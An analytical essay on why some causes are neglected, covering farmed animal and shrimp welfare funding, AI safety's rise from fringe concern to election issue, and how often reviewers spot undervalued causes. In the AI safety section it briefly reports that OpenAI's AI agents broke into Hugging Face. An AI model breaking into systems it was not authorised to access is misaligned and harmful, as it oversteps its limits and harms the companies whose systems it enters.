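For some farmed species, only very rough estimates exist. Lewis Bollard, who runs the farm animal programme at Coefficient Giving, writes in *The AI Windfall* (2026) that breeders raise between 160 million and 2.1 billion mice and other animals a year as food for snakes, and that frog and turtle farms hold between 400 million and 5 billion animals. Farmers also raise 170 billion to 700 billion fish a year to feed Chinese mandarin fish, which eat live prey. Bollard says the ranges are so wide because nobody has bothered to count properly. These animals are underconsidered, since a donor can't have weighed and rejected a problem whose size is so poorly known.

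An upper limit on the farmed animal movement's funding is easier to estimate than an exact figure. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) quotes Thom Norman, a co-founder of the donation platform FarmKind, as saying that the movement has historically had less to spend in a year than McDonald's earns in two weeks. McDonald's earned about $8.2 billion in 2024, so the movement's yearly budget would be under about $316 million worldwide, or less than half a cent for each land animal slaughtered. American shelters and rescue groups alone raise $2.8 billion, according to Oehlsen (2024), which is about nine times as much.

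### What people think of vegans and campaigners

Psychologists have mostly studied attitudes to people who don't eat animals. In 2017 Cara MacInnis and Gordon Hodson found that meat eaters rated vegetarians and vegans no higher than several common targets of prejudice, and rated only drug addicts clearly lower. The meat eaters also thought less of people who gave up meat for the sake of animals or the environment than of people who did so for their health.

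Julia Minson and Benoît Monin had already proposed in 2012 that meat eaters disparage vegetarians partly because they expect vegetarians to judge them. They asked meat eaters for words they associated with vegetarians, and 47 per cent offered at least one negative word. People who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior to them gave more negative words. In a second study, participants who first imagined how vegetarians would judge meat eaters rated vegetarians lower than participants who gave their ratings first.

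This supports the first step of the claim, that causes differ in status for reasons other than merit. Resentment at being judged has nothing to do with whether hens suffer in cages, and if anything it should be strongest when the accusation is hardest to answer.

But people who dislike vegans don't necessarily dislike everyone who helps farmed animals. In 2016, 78 per cent of voters in Massachusetts supported a ban on the sale of eggs from caged hens and of meat from closely confined pigs and calves. California passed a similar measure two years later with 63 per cent of the vote. Most of those voters ate meat. A donor who funds such a campaign but still eats chicken probably doesn't give people much reason to feel accused.

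Campaigners seem to have noticed the difference. In a comment on *EA Should Invest in Animal Liberation and Diet Change Advocacy*, Alistair Currie complains that effective altruism has pushed the animal movement so far towards welfare reforms that it is "scared to say its own name". Groups may ask for larger cages because they fear ridicule, or because companies will agree to larger cages but not to stop selling eggs. Either way, supporters leave out the parts of their own cause that have the lowest standing.

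Evidence on what people lose professionally is thin and mostly anecdotal. The zoologist Donald Griffin, who had helped discover that bats navigate by echo, met a hostile reception when he argued in 1976 that scientists should study animal consciousness. He was already eminent and kept working on the subject, but a doctoral student might have chosen another topic, and nobody would have recorded that choice.

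Pay is easier to observe than status. When Bollard left law school 12 years ago, he could have earned $160,000 at a law firm or $42,000 at an animal welfare group. Animal groups have had no money to compensate staff for low status, so recruits have had to give up income as well as any respect they lose. Bollard says salaries still trail those in comparable sectors, but a commenter, NickLaing, replied that the comparison relied on job boards where effective altruist groups advertise unusually well-paid jobs. Most people who work on poverty abroad earn far less than those advertisements suggest, even though their cause is respected.

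### Shrimp and ridicule

The Shrimp Welfare Project's electric stunners are meant to spare shrimp from slowly suffocating or dying in icy slurry. Animal Charity Evaluators lists as a risk that people will see the work as too "weird", and mentions the jokes and memes about it. It also notes that the charity's communications director takes outside advice before speaking to the media.

Its revenue still grew, from $390,902 in 2022, according to an earlier review by Animal Charity Evaluators, to $2.9 million in 2024. Most of the early money came from funders who were used to strange ideas. A commenter on Eevee (2024), *How much funding do invertebrate welfare organizations get?*, listed grants totaling about $2.7 million for 2022 and 2023 from Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, a group of funds for effective altruist donors.

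The loudest mockery came on Twitter and elsewhere after a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog published an appeal for the charity in November 2024. The blogger's reply, *Rebutting Every Objection To Giving To The Shrimp Welfare Project*, reports that readers had still given enough to spare about half a billion shrimp a painful death. At the blogger's figure of 15,000 shrimp per dollar, that is only about $33,000, which agrees with the "tens of thousands of dollars" in FarmKind's *International Shrimpact Day Fundraiser*.

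The attention led to a segment on *The Daily Show*, an American satirical news programme, in May 2025. Animal advocates on Our Hen House's podcast *The Hen Report* (2025) called the coverage mocking but thought humour had worked surprisingly well as an introduction to the subject. That November, FarmKind built a fundraiser around the joke, with $50,000 in matching funds. One of its debates, listed in *About International Shrimpact Day*, was about whether giving to poor people through the charity GiveDirectly instead of to shrimp was "a chump move".

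Ridicule brought the charity a lot of publicity and $33,000, about 1 per cent of its income for 2024. It didn't put off most of the big British supermarkets. By the time of the 2025 review, seven of the country's 11 main shrimp retailers had promised to buy stunned shrimp, helped by the offer of free machines. But the charity's larger donations depended on two or three funders, one of which left in 2024, partly because unpopular causes took so much effort to defend. Mockery can attract hundreds of small donors who enjoy the argument and still deter a large donor who matters more to the budget. There may also be foundations that never considered shrimp because the idea sounded ridiculous, and no one can count them.

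In 2024 Jon Stewart, the host of *The Daily Show*, also showed how much money a popular animal can raise when he said a tearful farewell to his dog on air. CBS News' *Death of Jon Stewart's dog prompts flood of donations to animal shelter* reports that the shelter the dog came from received nearly $50,000 in five days. Stewart's fame, his obvious grief and his naming of a particular shelter gave his appeal advantages unrelated to the standing of dogs, but viewers didn't need anyone to explain why a dog's welfare mattered.

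### Belief, price and political power

Many people give nothing to help shrimp because they think shrimp don't matter much, and some of them have considered the question carefully. Rethink Priorities found the research insufficient to say whether shrimp are sentient (able to feel anything). British law has recognised them as sentient since 2022, on a precautionary reading of the evidence. Readers of Bentham's Bulldog also raised serious objections. Henry Howard argued that the reasoning for helping shrimp would also make the suffering of mites and nematode worms more important than every human concern, which he took as a sign that the reasoning was flawed.

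To study this kind of belief, Lucius Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber developed a questionnaire in 2019 that measures speciesism, the tendency to value individuals differently because of their species. People's scores were stable over four weeks and predicted whether they gave money and time to help animals. Participants valued some species less than others even after the researchers accounted for beliefs about how intelligent and sentient the animals were. If someone sincerely values pigs less than dogs, that is enough to explain why they give to a dog shelter, whether or not the gift earns them respect.

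This is the most serious rival explanation for the neglect of farmed animals, because it accounts for the gap between pets and livestock without appealing to stigma. But it doesn't show that the ranking is sound judgement. In experiments that Brock Bastian and colleagues published in 2012, people attributed less of a mind to an animal when they were about to eat meat, partly to make themselves comfortable eating it. This bias comes from appetite and guilt, and would persist even if everyone admired vegans.

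Habit and price affect what people buy more than what they donate. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, a research group, found that 49 per cent of American adults said they supported a ban on factory farming. Yet Americans each eat more than 220 pounds of red meat and poultry a year, nearly all of it from factory farms. When Massachusetts voted to ban hen cages, only a small minority of the country's hens were cage-free.

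Some people in such polls are probably just giving an agreeable answer. But a shopper who wants to help hens also faces a free-rider problem. Cage-free eggs cost more, and buying one carton makes almost no difference, whereas a law makes everyone pay at once. A person can consistently vote for the ban and buy the cheap eggs in the meantime. Because people vote in secret, the large majorities suggest real sympathy for hens, so a lack of sympathy is a poor explanation for the small budgets of groups that campaign against cages.

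Chickens turn grain into protein very efficiently, which keeps their meat cheap and makes alternatives hard to sell. Producers are also well organised. American pork producers fought California's law as far as the Supreme Court, lost in 2023 and then asked Congress to override the law. In 2024, Florida and Alabama banned the sale of meat grown from cells. A donor could reasonably conclude that funding campaigns for legislation is unlikely to be worthwhile.

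Low status is a weaker reason to avoid campaigns aimed at companies, which have bypassed legislators by threatening retailers' reputations. Here the desire for respect helps the animals, because a supermarket that doesn't care about hens can still care about being seen to abuse them.

### What a dollar buys

The third step of the claim requires that additional work on a cause be highly valuable because the cause has been neglected. In 2019, saulius estimated that between 2005 and 2018, campaigns to improve chickens' lives affected 9 to 120 years of chicken life for each dollar spent, with an average estimate of 41.

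To compare this with helping people, one has to decide how much a hen's welfare matters. If leaving a cage improves a year of a hen's life by a fifth of what a good year is worth to her, a dollar buys the equivalent of 41 × 0.2 = 8.2 good hen-years. GiveWell's best charities save a human life for roughly $5,000, so if that person lives another 50 years, a dollar buys about 0.01 years of human life.

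| Value of a hen's year relative to a human's | Human years' worth of good per dollar | Compared with saving human lives |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.7 | 270 times as good |
| One hundredth | 0.08 | 8 times as good |
| One thousandth | 0.008 | Slightly worse |
| Zero | 0 | No good at all |

A weight of one third is close to the middle estimate from Rethink Priorities, which compared the behaviour and brains of different species, but its range runs from 0.002 to 0.87. Spending on hens breaks even with spending on people at a weight of about one eight-hundredth, or about one forty-fifth using the low figure of 9 years per dollar and a gain of a twentieth instead of a fifth. So these campaigns should look extraordinarily cheap to a donor who gives hens any substantial weight, but not to one who gives them almost none. The cost-effectiveness estimate doesn't show which donor is right. It is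 also an average for past campaigns, and groups probably persuaded the most willing companies first.

Estimates for shrimp are even more sensitive to assumptions. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplies 15,000 shrimp per dollar by a report's estimate that shrimp suffer about 19 per cent as intensely as humans, and concludes that a dollar does as much good as giving 2,850 people a painless death. When the blogger assumes 20,000 shrimp per dollar, but only a 20 per cent chance of intense pain and a tenth of the intensity, the figure drops to 76.

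Animal Charity Evaluators uses a different unit, a day of suffering adjusted for its severity. It estimates that each dollar spent on stunning spares 10,000 shrimp a worse death and averts 48 such days, or about seven minutes per shrimp. The shrimp charity's programme to clean ponds in India reaches about a tenth as many animals per dollar but averts an estimated 729 days, because bad water affects shrimp for much of their lives. The evaluators gave these figures only moderate weight in their recommendation. They also saw a small risk that a badly used stunner could make a shrimp's death worse.

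### New money from AI companies

In August 2026 Bollard reported that people who had recently become rich from AI had already donated tens of millions of dollars that year to help farmed animals. Fore puts his estimate at roughly $40 million by late July, which is at least an eighth of what the whole movement used to spend in a year.

The money may have come because the cause gained status. Fore traces much of it to August 2025, when Bollard appeared on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer many AI researchers follow. Patel offered to match $250,000 in donations through FarmKind, and donors claimed the full match in less than two days. Patel and Bollard then held informal dinners at AI companies, including OpenAI, to discuss factory farming with staff.

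If low standing was the obstacle, an endorsement from an admired non-expert should raise funding, and Patel comes close to being one. But his listeners also heard a specialist present facts and arguments for an hour, so they may have changed their minds about the problem without changing their view of the people who work on it. Patel's campaign raised $2.3 million, plus about $200,000 in repeat gifts, and the total is only about 6 per cent of the $40 million. Other listeners may have given elsewhere, but no one has traced their gifts.

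The simpler explanation is that people who already took the cause seriously became rich. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, where concern for chickens has been normal for more than a decade. American donors in general give about 0.015 per cent of their money to domestic work on farm animals (Oehlsen's $90 million divided by the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025). *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites an estimate that AI companies could add $37 billion a year to intended giving. If AI donors gave the same share as other Americans, farm animals would get about $5 million of that. They received eight times as much in seven months, before most of the expected wealth was available to give.

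There is also little sign that the wider public has changed its mind. Veit (2026), in *Bryan Caplan vs Effective Altruism*, describes the movement in September as suddenly a favourite target of conservative activists on the social network X, though mainly over AI. Most of the increase therefore probably reflects new wealth in an unusual subculture, with Patel's endorsement speeding it up. That fits a modest version of the claim, in which standing matters among a donor's own friends and colleagues, but it fits equally well with the view that effective altruists have different values. The dinners offered both arguments and company, so they can't show which explanation is right.

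People already disagree about how to spend the new money. In the open letter *An action plan for a plant based future* (2026), Beyond Cage Free asks the AI industry and effective altruists to fund a shift to plant-based food. In *Factory Farming 2.0* (2026), Collectively Gary objects that donors are paying for technology that makes animal farming more profitable, and cites a charity that was hiring staff to run a commercial chicken farm. If the critics are right, some of the new money could do harm. Even if they are wrong, the next dollar will probably do less good than when the movement was poorer.

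Much larger donations may follow. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, but many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. The company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their stakes, worth about $112 billion. One per cent of that would fund the movement's work at its old level for more than three years. Bollard expects a shortage of talented people to replace the shortage of money. Low status could then matter more, since it probably deters staff more than donors.

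## AI safety, from fringe concern to political dispute

Shrimp and insect welfare were unpopular causes ten years ago and still are, so it is hard to know how much more money they would attract if they were respected. AI safety, work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control, also began as a fringe subject but gained respect within about a decade. Money and researchers should have arrived after the field gained respect if low status had been holding it back, or after AI systems became capable if people had been waiting for evidence.

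### From two institutes to a billion dollars

Until 2014, two small groups did almost all the work on AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found in 2000, studied the mathematics of idealised intelligent agents. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, took a more philosophical approach to threats to humanity's long-term future.

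In April 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the cosmologist Max Tegmark published an article asking whether people could control advanced AI at all. *Diary of a doomer* calls it the first loud attempt to warn the public. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out a few months later, and in October Elon Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tegmark co-founded, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico, kept journalists away, and released an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI beneficial.

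| Year | What changed | Size of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Superintelligence*, and warnings from Hawking and Musk | $1.75 million spent |
| 2015 | The open letter | $3.3 million spent |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus | $6.6 million spent |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November | About 400 staff |
| 2023 | Leading scientists and executives warn of extinction, and governments set up safety institutes | $242 million in recorded grants over 2022 and 2023 |
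| 2024 | At least 24 new organisations start | $111 million in grants |
| 2025 | The British and American institutes drop "safety" from their names | About 1,100 staff |
| 2026 | AI safety becomes an election issue in the United States | More than $1 billion in grants expected |

The spending figures up to 2016 come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), and the total for 2024 comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. *A genealogy of AI safety* supplies the figure for 2022 and 2023 and the count of new organisations. The forecast for 2026 comes from Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). These sources don't all measure the same thing. For example, the early totals include the cost of company researchers, while the later ones cover only grants.

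The staff numbers from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) are surely too low because they cover only organisations it identified as working on AI safety. A researcher at one Berkeley centre replied that the centre had about 18 people working on technical safety, not the 10 listed. *Safety Research & Resources* cites an 80,000 Hours estimate of several thousand people, including those at universities and AI companies.

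A few rich donors account for much of the early growth. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gave $6.5 million, mostly from Musk, to 37 researchers. AI Impacts assumed that the researchers spent 37 per cent of it in 2016, or $2.4 million, which is nearly three-quarters of the field's growth that year. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made AI safety a focus in 2016, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Its grants for technical safety research rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43 million in 2017, though $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI.

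Governments became major funders in 2023. *A genealogy of AI safety* attributes $159 million to the British institute alone. But respect did not always lead to resources. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power over four years. It disbanded the team ten months later.

### Researchers who kept quiet

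Hendrycks and Mazeika listed a lack of respectability among their reasons why a problem might be neglected, and some well-known researchers have described something like it. Shane Legg, who according to TIME popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" and has led DeepMind's technical safety team, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that talking about the idea in the early 2000s had put a person on the lunatic fringe. When he and his colleagues started DeepMind in 2010, people at conferences still rolled their eyes. Although Legg didn't hide his interest, such reactions might have led a student to do so.

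Other researchers did keep quiet. In May 2023 Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that people believed only a handful of researchers were worried, when many had been expressing concern in private. If he was right about how many there were, this was pluralistic ignorance. He had an interest in making the concern sound widespread, but the signatures support his claim.

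Such testimony is scarce, and some of it points to reasons other than fear of ridicule. Bengio has said that he knew the arguments for years before he took them seriously, partly because he wanted to feel good about his own work. That is closer to the discomfort a meat eater feels when thinking about pigs. Hinton said he had expected systems this capable to be 30 to 50 years away. Ridicule and honest judgement can also be hard to tell apart. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The remark made people who worried about AI look silly, but it also expressed a sincere view that the danger was remote.

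Embarrassment affected what the field did as well as who joined it. AI Impacts noted in 2017 that there was little public outreach, largely because every organisation was afraid of framing the subject badly. Some advocates were still uneasy after Nobel laureates endorsed the concern. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* urges them to stop treating it as a shameful belief, arguing that listeners take their cue from the speaker. If so, advocates who expect scorn may make it more likely.

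### Whether respect or evidence came first

AI safety first rose in standing before there was much evidence. In 2014 AI systems could recognise objects in photographs and play simple video games, but none could hold a useful conversation. The rise came from a philosopher's careful book and endorsements by several famous people. Hawking was an admired non-expert, whose endorsement should help a cause with low standing, and funding roughly doubled in each of the next two years. But Hawking's co-author Russell was one of the best-known experts in AI, and much of the new money came from Musk, who may have been persuaded by the arguments.

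*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) also found a significant rise in research papers from 2015, and described work on value alignment, which tries to give AI systems goals that match people's own, as growing suddenly from "relative obscurity". But the paper used a broad definition of safety, and the largest source of growth was research on explaining how AI systems reach their decisions. Hospitals and carmakers want that research regardless of Bostrom's arguments.

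Over the next few years, funding for AI safety grew faster than its reputation. Open Philanthropy's yearly grants for technical safety research reached about $82 million in 2021, before ChatGPT was released and while many AI researchers still thought the subject eccentric. Open Philanthropy was more or less the rich patron that Yudkowsky thought such a field needs. In 2019, for instance, it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. One willing donor can therefore do a lot for a disreputable cause, though it helped that AI researchers could move into safety work without leaving a field that was itself becoming fashionable.

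In 2023 the evidence clearly came first. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (Krueger, 2023) describes how the White House press secretary laughed that spring when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone. Hinton left Google in May, and the statement on extinction appeared at the end of the month. By July the White House had obtained safety promises from seven AI companies, and in November Britain held an international summit on the subject.

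Hinton and Bengio were unconcerned at first, so by Trammell's reasoning their change of mind was better evidence than the support of people who had always been worried. Publishing all the names together also meant nobody had to sign first. This avoided the problem in Granovetter's crowd, where one missing supporter can stop almost everyone else from acting.

The sequence of events suggests that specialists became concerned because they saw what AI systems could do, and that officials who couldn't judge the systems themselves then trusted the specialists because of their reputations. The cause's low status probably delayed this, but nobody knows by how long. The White House press secretary laughed at the question after GPT-4 had been released, so evidence alone had not persuaded everyone, though the secretary may have laughed only because the question was so blunt.

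Before FTX collapsed in scandal in November 2022, its founder's charitable fund had given AI safety an estimated $32 million in half a year. Effective altruism lost this funding and much of its good reputation, but AI safety kept growing. A cause can evidently gain respect while the movement that promoted it loses respect, at least if scientists outside the movement start to speak for it.

### Public concern and official scorn

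In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and published a post about it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how millions of people then learned that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction, often at 10 or 20 per cent. People also had a more concrete reason to worry, because OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

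A *Politico* poll that month asked 2,064 American adults about the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought it almost certain, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent moderate, a total of 63 per cent. Nearly half wanted to pause AI development, and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. At the end of the month, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of its respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival.

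Senior officials attacked effective altruism, the movement most closely associated with concern about AI safety. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that its head, Pete Hegseth, complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Emil Michael, an under secretary in the department, called the movement's ideology dangerous. Forlini suggests that opponents of regulation were trying to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to laws, but that public concern seemed to grow instead.

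The *Politico* poll can't show that the attacks backfired, because the pollsters interviewed people between 13 and 15 September, around the time the department posted its slogan. A longer comparison suggests that political loyalty matters. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was 44 per cent among conservatives. Scorn from Republican leaders may have kept conservatives from becoming more worried, or they may trust a government of their own party to handle the problem. Even so, 60 per cent of Trump voters in the *Politico* poll saw at least a moderate risk.

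People can fear AI without respecting those who work on AI safety. In the *Politico* poll, only about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26 per cent called the warnings marketing. Officials can also adopt some of a movement's concerns while scorning it. In October a government body called the Super Intelligence Force asked for a report on AI risks, including whether people can control the models, and assigned Michael to set up a system for reporting incidents.

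Safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on candidates of both parties in the 2026 elections, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Some of the donors worked at AI companies. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving because he feared industry money would frighten politicians into silence.

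The industry's main political fund, Leading the Future, began with more than $100 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the fund received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a planned gift of $25 million, partly because his staff revolted. A spokesman for another large donor, the investor Ron Conway, said that Conway regretted giving at all.

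Brockman's withdrawn gift is some of the clearest evidence that respect affects where money goes. He had already given $25 million and planned to double it, so he presumably thought the fund useful, but he changed course after colleagues objected. They could also have quit, which is a serious risk for a company that depends on scarce researchers. Their disapproval fell on a donor who opposed AI regulation, so among people who work in AI, the stigma had partly shifted from advocates of AI safety to opponents of regulation.

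The election results are weaker evidence about AI safety. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that all 11 candidates opposed by two of the groups critical of the industry lost. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. But many people dislike data centres for local reasons, such as their demand for electricity. The groups may also have chosen to oppose candidates who were already likely to lose.

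### Safety spending and AI spending

AI safety is no longer small for an unpopular cause, but its funding is still tiny compared with investment in the AI industry. AI Impacts estimated that equity deals with AI startups were worth about $5 billion in 2016, roughly 760 times what the field spent on safety that year. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States alone, 980 times the $111 million in safety grants. Safety funding grew 17-fold over those eight years, but no faster than investment in the industry.

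The second ratio is somewhat too high because it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers. The 2025 staff analysis counts 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If each cost $1 million a year, the ratio would fall to about 560. It may have fallen further in 2026, because with $1 billion in safety grants, AI investment would have to reach almost $1 trillion to match the 2024 ratio.

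The ratio of safety spending to industry spending cannot show that safety is underfunded. Much of the industry's money pays for chips and electricity, which safety researchers need less of, and making something safe can cost much less than building it. A better measure is how much good the next dollar would do. If returns are logarithmic and the problem stayed the same, a dollar in 2014 would have done about 570 times as much good as a dollar in a year when the field receives $1 billion.

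In 2014 nobody had a capable general system to experiment on, and much early research assumed designs that engineers never used. Donors lost interest in MIRI's kind of mathematics once large language models became the main concern, and in 2024 MIRI turned from research to communications and policy. Funding research on the wrong kind of system may do very little, even when few others are funding the field.

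Some early work lasted, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly as a safety method, and it then became a standard way to make chatbots helpful. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Its success complicates estimates of the value of early safety work, because the method also helped to sell the systems that safety researchers were worried about.

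The next large sums will probably come from the AI industry. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their stakes, and Pollard reports that the company has also pledged 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion if that means 5 per cent of the whole company. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, recalls that when he and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, were doctoral students, they discussed which charitable causes do the most good. So some of the people with AI fortunes to give away were interested in this question long before they were rich.

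AI safety's funding creates a conflict of interest. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, to help investigate. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that future funding of this kind depends on the value of the companies that these groups examine. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and that other people should take the lead. A safety group can be rich and respected in San Francisco but lack credibility elsewhere because of who funds it. A much smaller donor with no AI shares could help with that problem, while more money from the same source wouldn't.

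### Work that is still short of people

By early 2026, AI safety was shorter on people than on money. Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving, estimated that between 30 and 60 people in the world were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. If they had $1 billion a year to direct, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. He said he regularly saw promising proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them.

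Another grantmaker there, Peter Favaloro, agreed that a lack of staff had limited the funder's technical grants, but had been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Both can be true if, as Hazell says, grantmakers spend much of their time finding founders and helping to design projects that don't exist yet.

Stigma doesn't seem to explain the shortage. MATS now accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, so plenty of people want to enter the field. It lacks people with the experience to lead a team or judge a proposal. The field employed about 400 people in 2022, too few to have trained many such people by 2026.

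Respect may still influence which jobs people take within AI safety. Hazell describes grantmaking as largely invisible work, because a grantmaker's colleagues rarely learn which grants were good, whereas a researcher can get credit for a paper. He thinks people underrate the job partly for other reasons, such as misunderstanding what it involves. Grantmakers do get some respect for having influence. Hazell took the job because he needed an income and no other AI safety job was open to him.

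Commercial value affects the choice of research more visibly. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. The companies published no papers on preventing dangerous interactions between several AI systems or on controlling a system that might be working against its developers.

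Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. They expected companies' incentives to stay weak for three kinds: safety in groups of AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, and deliberately building small misaligned models to study. Companies may do such work without publishing it, and their staff may care about safety for its own sake. Still, outside money for these three kinds seems least likely to replace work a company would have done anyway.

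The staff analysis shows a similar pattern a year later. Its 2025 list puts 122 people at organisations that mainly study interpretability, 11 at those that study groups of AI systems, and one at ARIA, a British government agency working on provably safe AI. ARIA has committed about $74 million to AI safety, so many of the people it funds must work elsewhere. The numbers for small specialisms are therefore rough, but miscounting is unlikely to explain all of the tenfold difference between interpretability and work on groups of AI systems.

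Interpretability also shows that a subject can attract researchers without much charitable money. The number of papers on it rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, although *A genealogy of AI safety* records only about $1 million in grants for it. Companies pay for some of this work because it helps them understand their products. Researchers may also choose it because it is interesting and brings visible results, but these motives would be hard to separate from a wish for credit.

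### Prestige within effective altruism

AI safety has had high standing among effective altruists for years, with fellowships, paid training and well-funded university groups that few other causes could match. In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AI. Critics within the movement say that young people now pick AI safety because impressive friends work on it, and stop comparing it with malaria or factory farming.

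Too much respect can distort choices even if a cause deserves most of the attention it gets. Suppose that in the two-cause model, A is every other cause and B is AI safety, which now brings the 4 extra points of respect. People then move from the best split, 25 in A and 75 in B, to about 13 in A and 87 in B. At that point, one more person would do 7.7 points of good in A but only 3.4 in B, so a newcomer should join A even though B is three times as valuable.

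The model can't show that effective altruists have reached that point. AI safety's prestige within the movement rose as evidence grew that AI was advancing quickly, and someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years has good reason to work on it first. The prestige of one cause can also help other causes, as the new donors to digital minds and farmed animals suggest.

Critics also worry that respectability changes what people in AI safety work on. Within effective altruism, people gain respect by trying to prevent catastrophe, but in government or a large company they may gain more by working on whatever AI issue is in the news, such as chatbots that give biased answers. A person who joined AI safety partly for the respect could drift towards those issues without noticing. The shift could also be tactical, since officials may listen more readily to an adviser who has already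 helped with a familiar problem.

The attacks that began in September 2026 are a partial test of how much prestige matters. If many people joined AI safety for the respect, some should now leave, or at least avoid any connection with effective altruism, starting with those who work closest to the Trump administration. People who joined to work on the problem itself have less reason to leave, though they may also drop the effective altruism label if it makes officials less willing to meet them.

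## Can undervalued causes be recognised in advance?

A few donors paid for AI safety research while most AI researchers still thought the subject eccentric. This suggests that people can sometimes spot an undervalued cause before everyone else does, as the fourth step of the claim requires. But it doesn't show how many worthless causes other donors would fund by reasoning the same way.

### How often a careful review is right

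Suppose people dismiss 1,000 causes, of which 10 are excellent and the rest are a waste of money. A careful reviewer approves 80 per cent of the excellent causes and only 5 per cent of the others. That makes 8 excellent causes and about 50 bad ones (5 per cent of 990), so only about 14 per cent of the approved causes are excellent. The share is low because there are 99 bad causes for every excellent one, so even a small error rate lets many through.

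Whether 14 per cent is good enough depends on what it costs to learn more. Suppose a review costs $20,000 and a trial project that would expose a bad cause costs $500,000. Reviewing all 1,000 causes and trying out the 58 that pass would cost about $49 million, or about $6 million for each excellent cause. That is a bargain if each can put $100 million to very good use.

Without trials, a donor who gives $10 million to each of the 58 causes spends $580 million, of which $80 million reaches excellent causes. If the other causes achieve nothing, the excellent ones have to do more than seven times as much good per dollar as the donor's usual grants to make up for the money spent on the rest. Someone choosing a career has a harder choice, because nobody can try out 58 careers.

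A second, equally accurate reviewer would raise the share of excellent causes, among those both approve, to 72 per cent if the two made their mistakes independently. Reviewers who have the same friends and read the same blogs probably don't make independent mistakes. The result also depends heavily on how many dismissed causes are excellent, which nobody knows. If only 1 in 1,000 is excellent, fewer than 2 per cent of the first reviewer's approvals are right. If 100 in 1,000 are excellent, 64 per cent of those approvals are right.

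### Asteroids and the giggle factor

Outsiders could have checked the merit of asteroid detection while it was still being mocked. The astronomer Fletcher Watson warned in 1941 that an asteroid a few miles wide might hit the Earth. Forty years later, a NASA workshop compared the danger with other natural hazards. An asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 100,000 years, and a somewhat larger one could threaten civilisation. According to Chapman's *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998), impacts kill hundreds of people a year when averaged over time, about as many as some familiar natural disasters.

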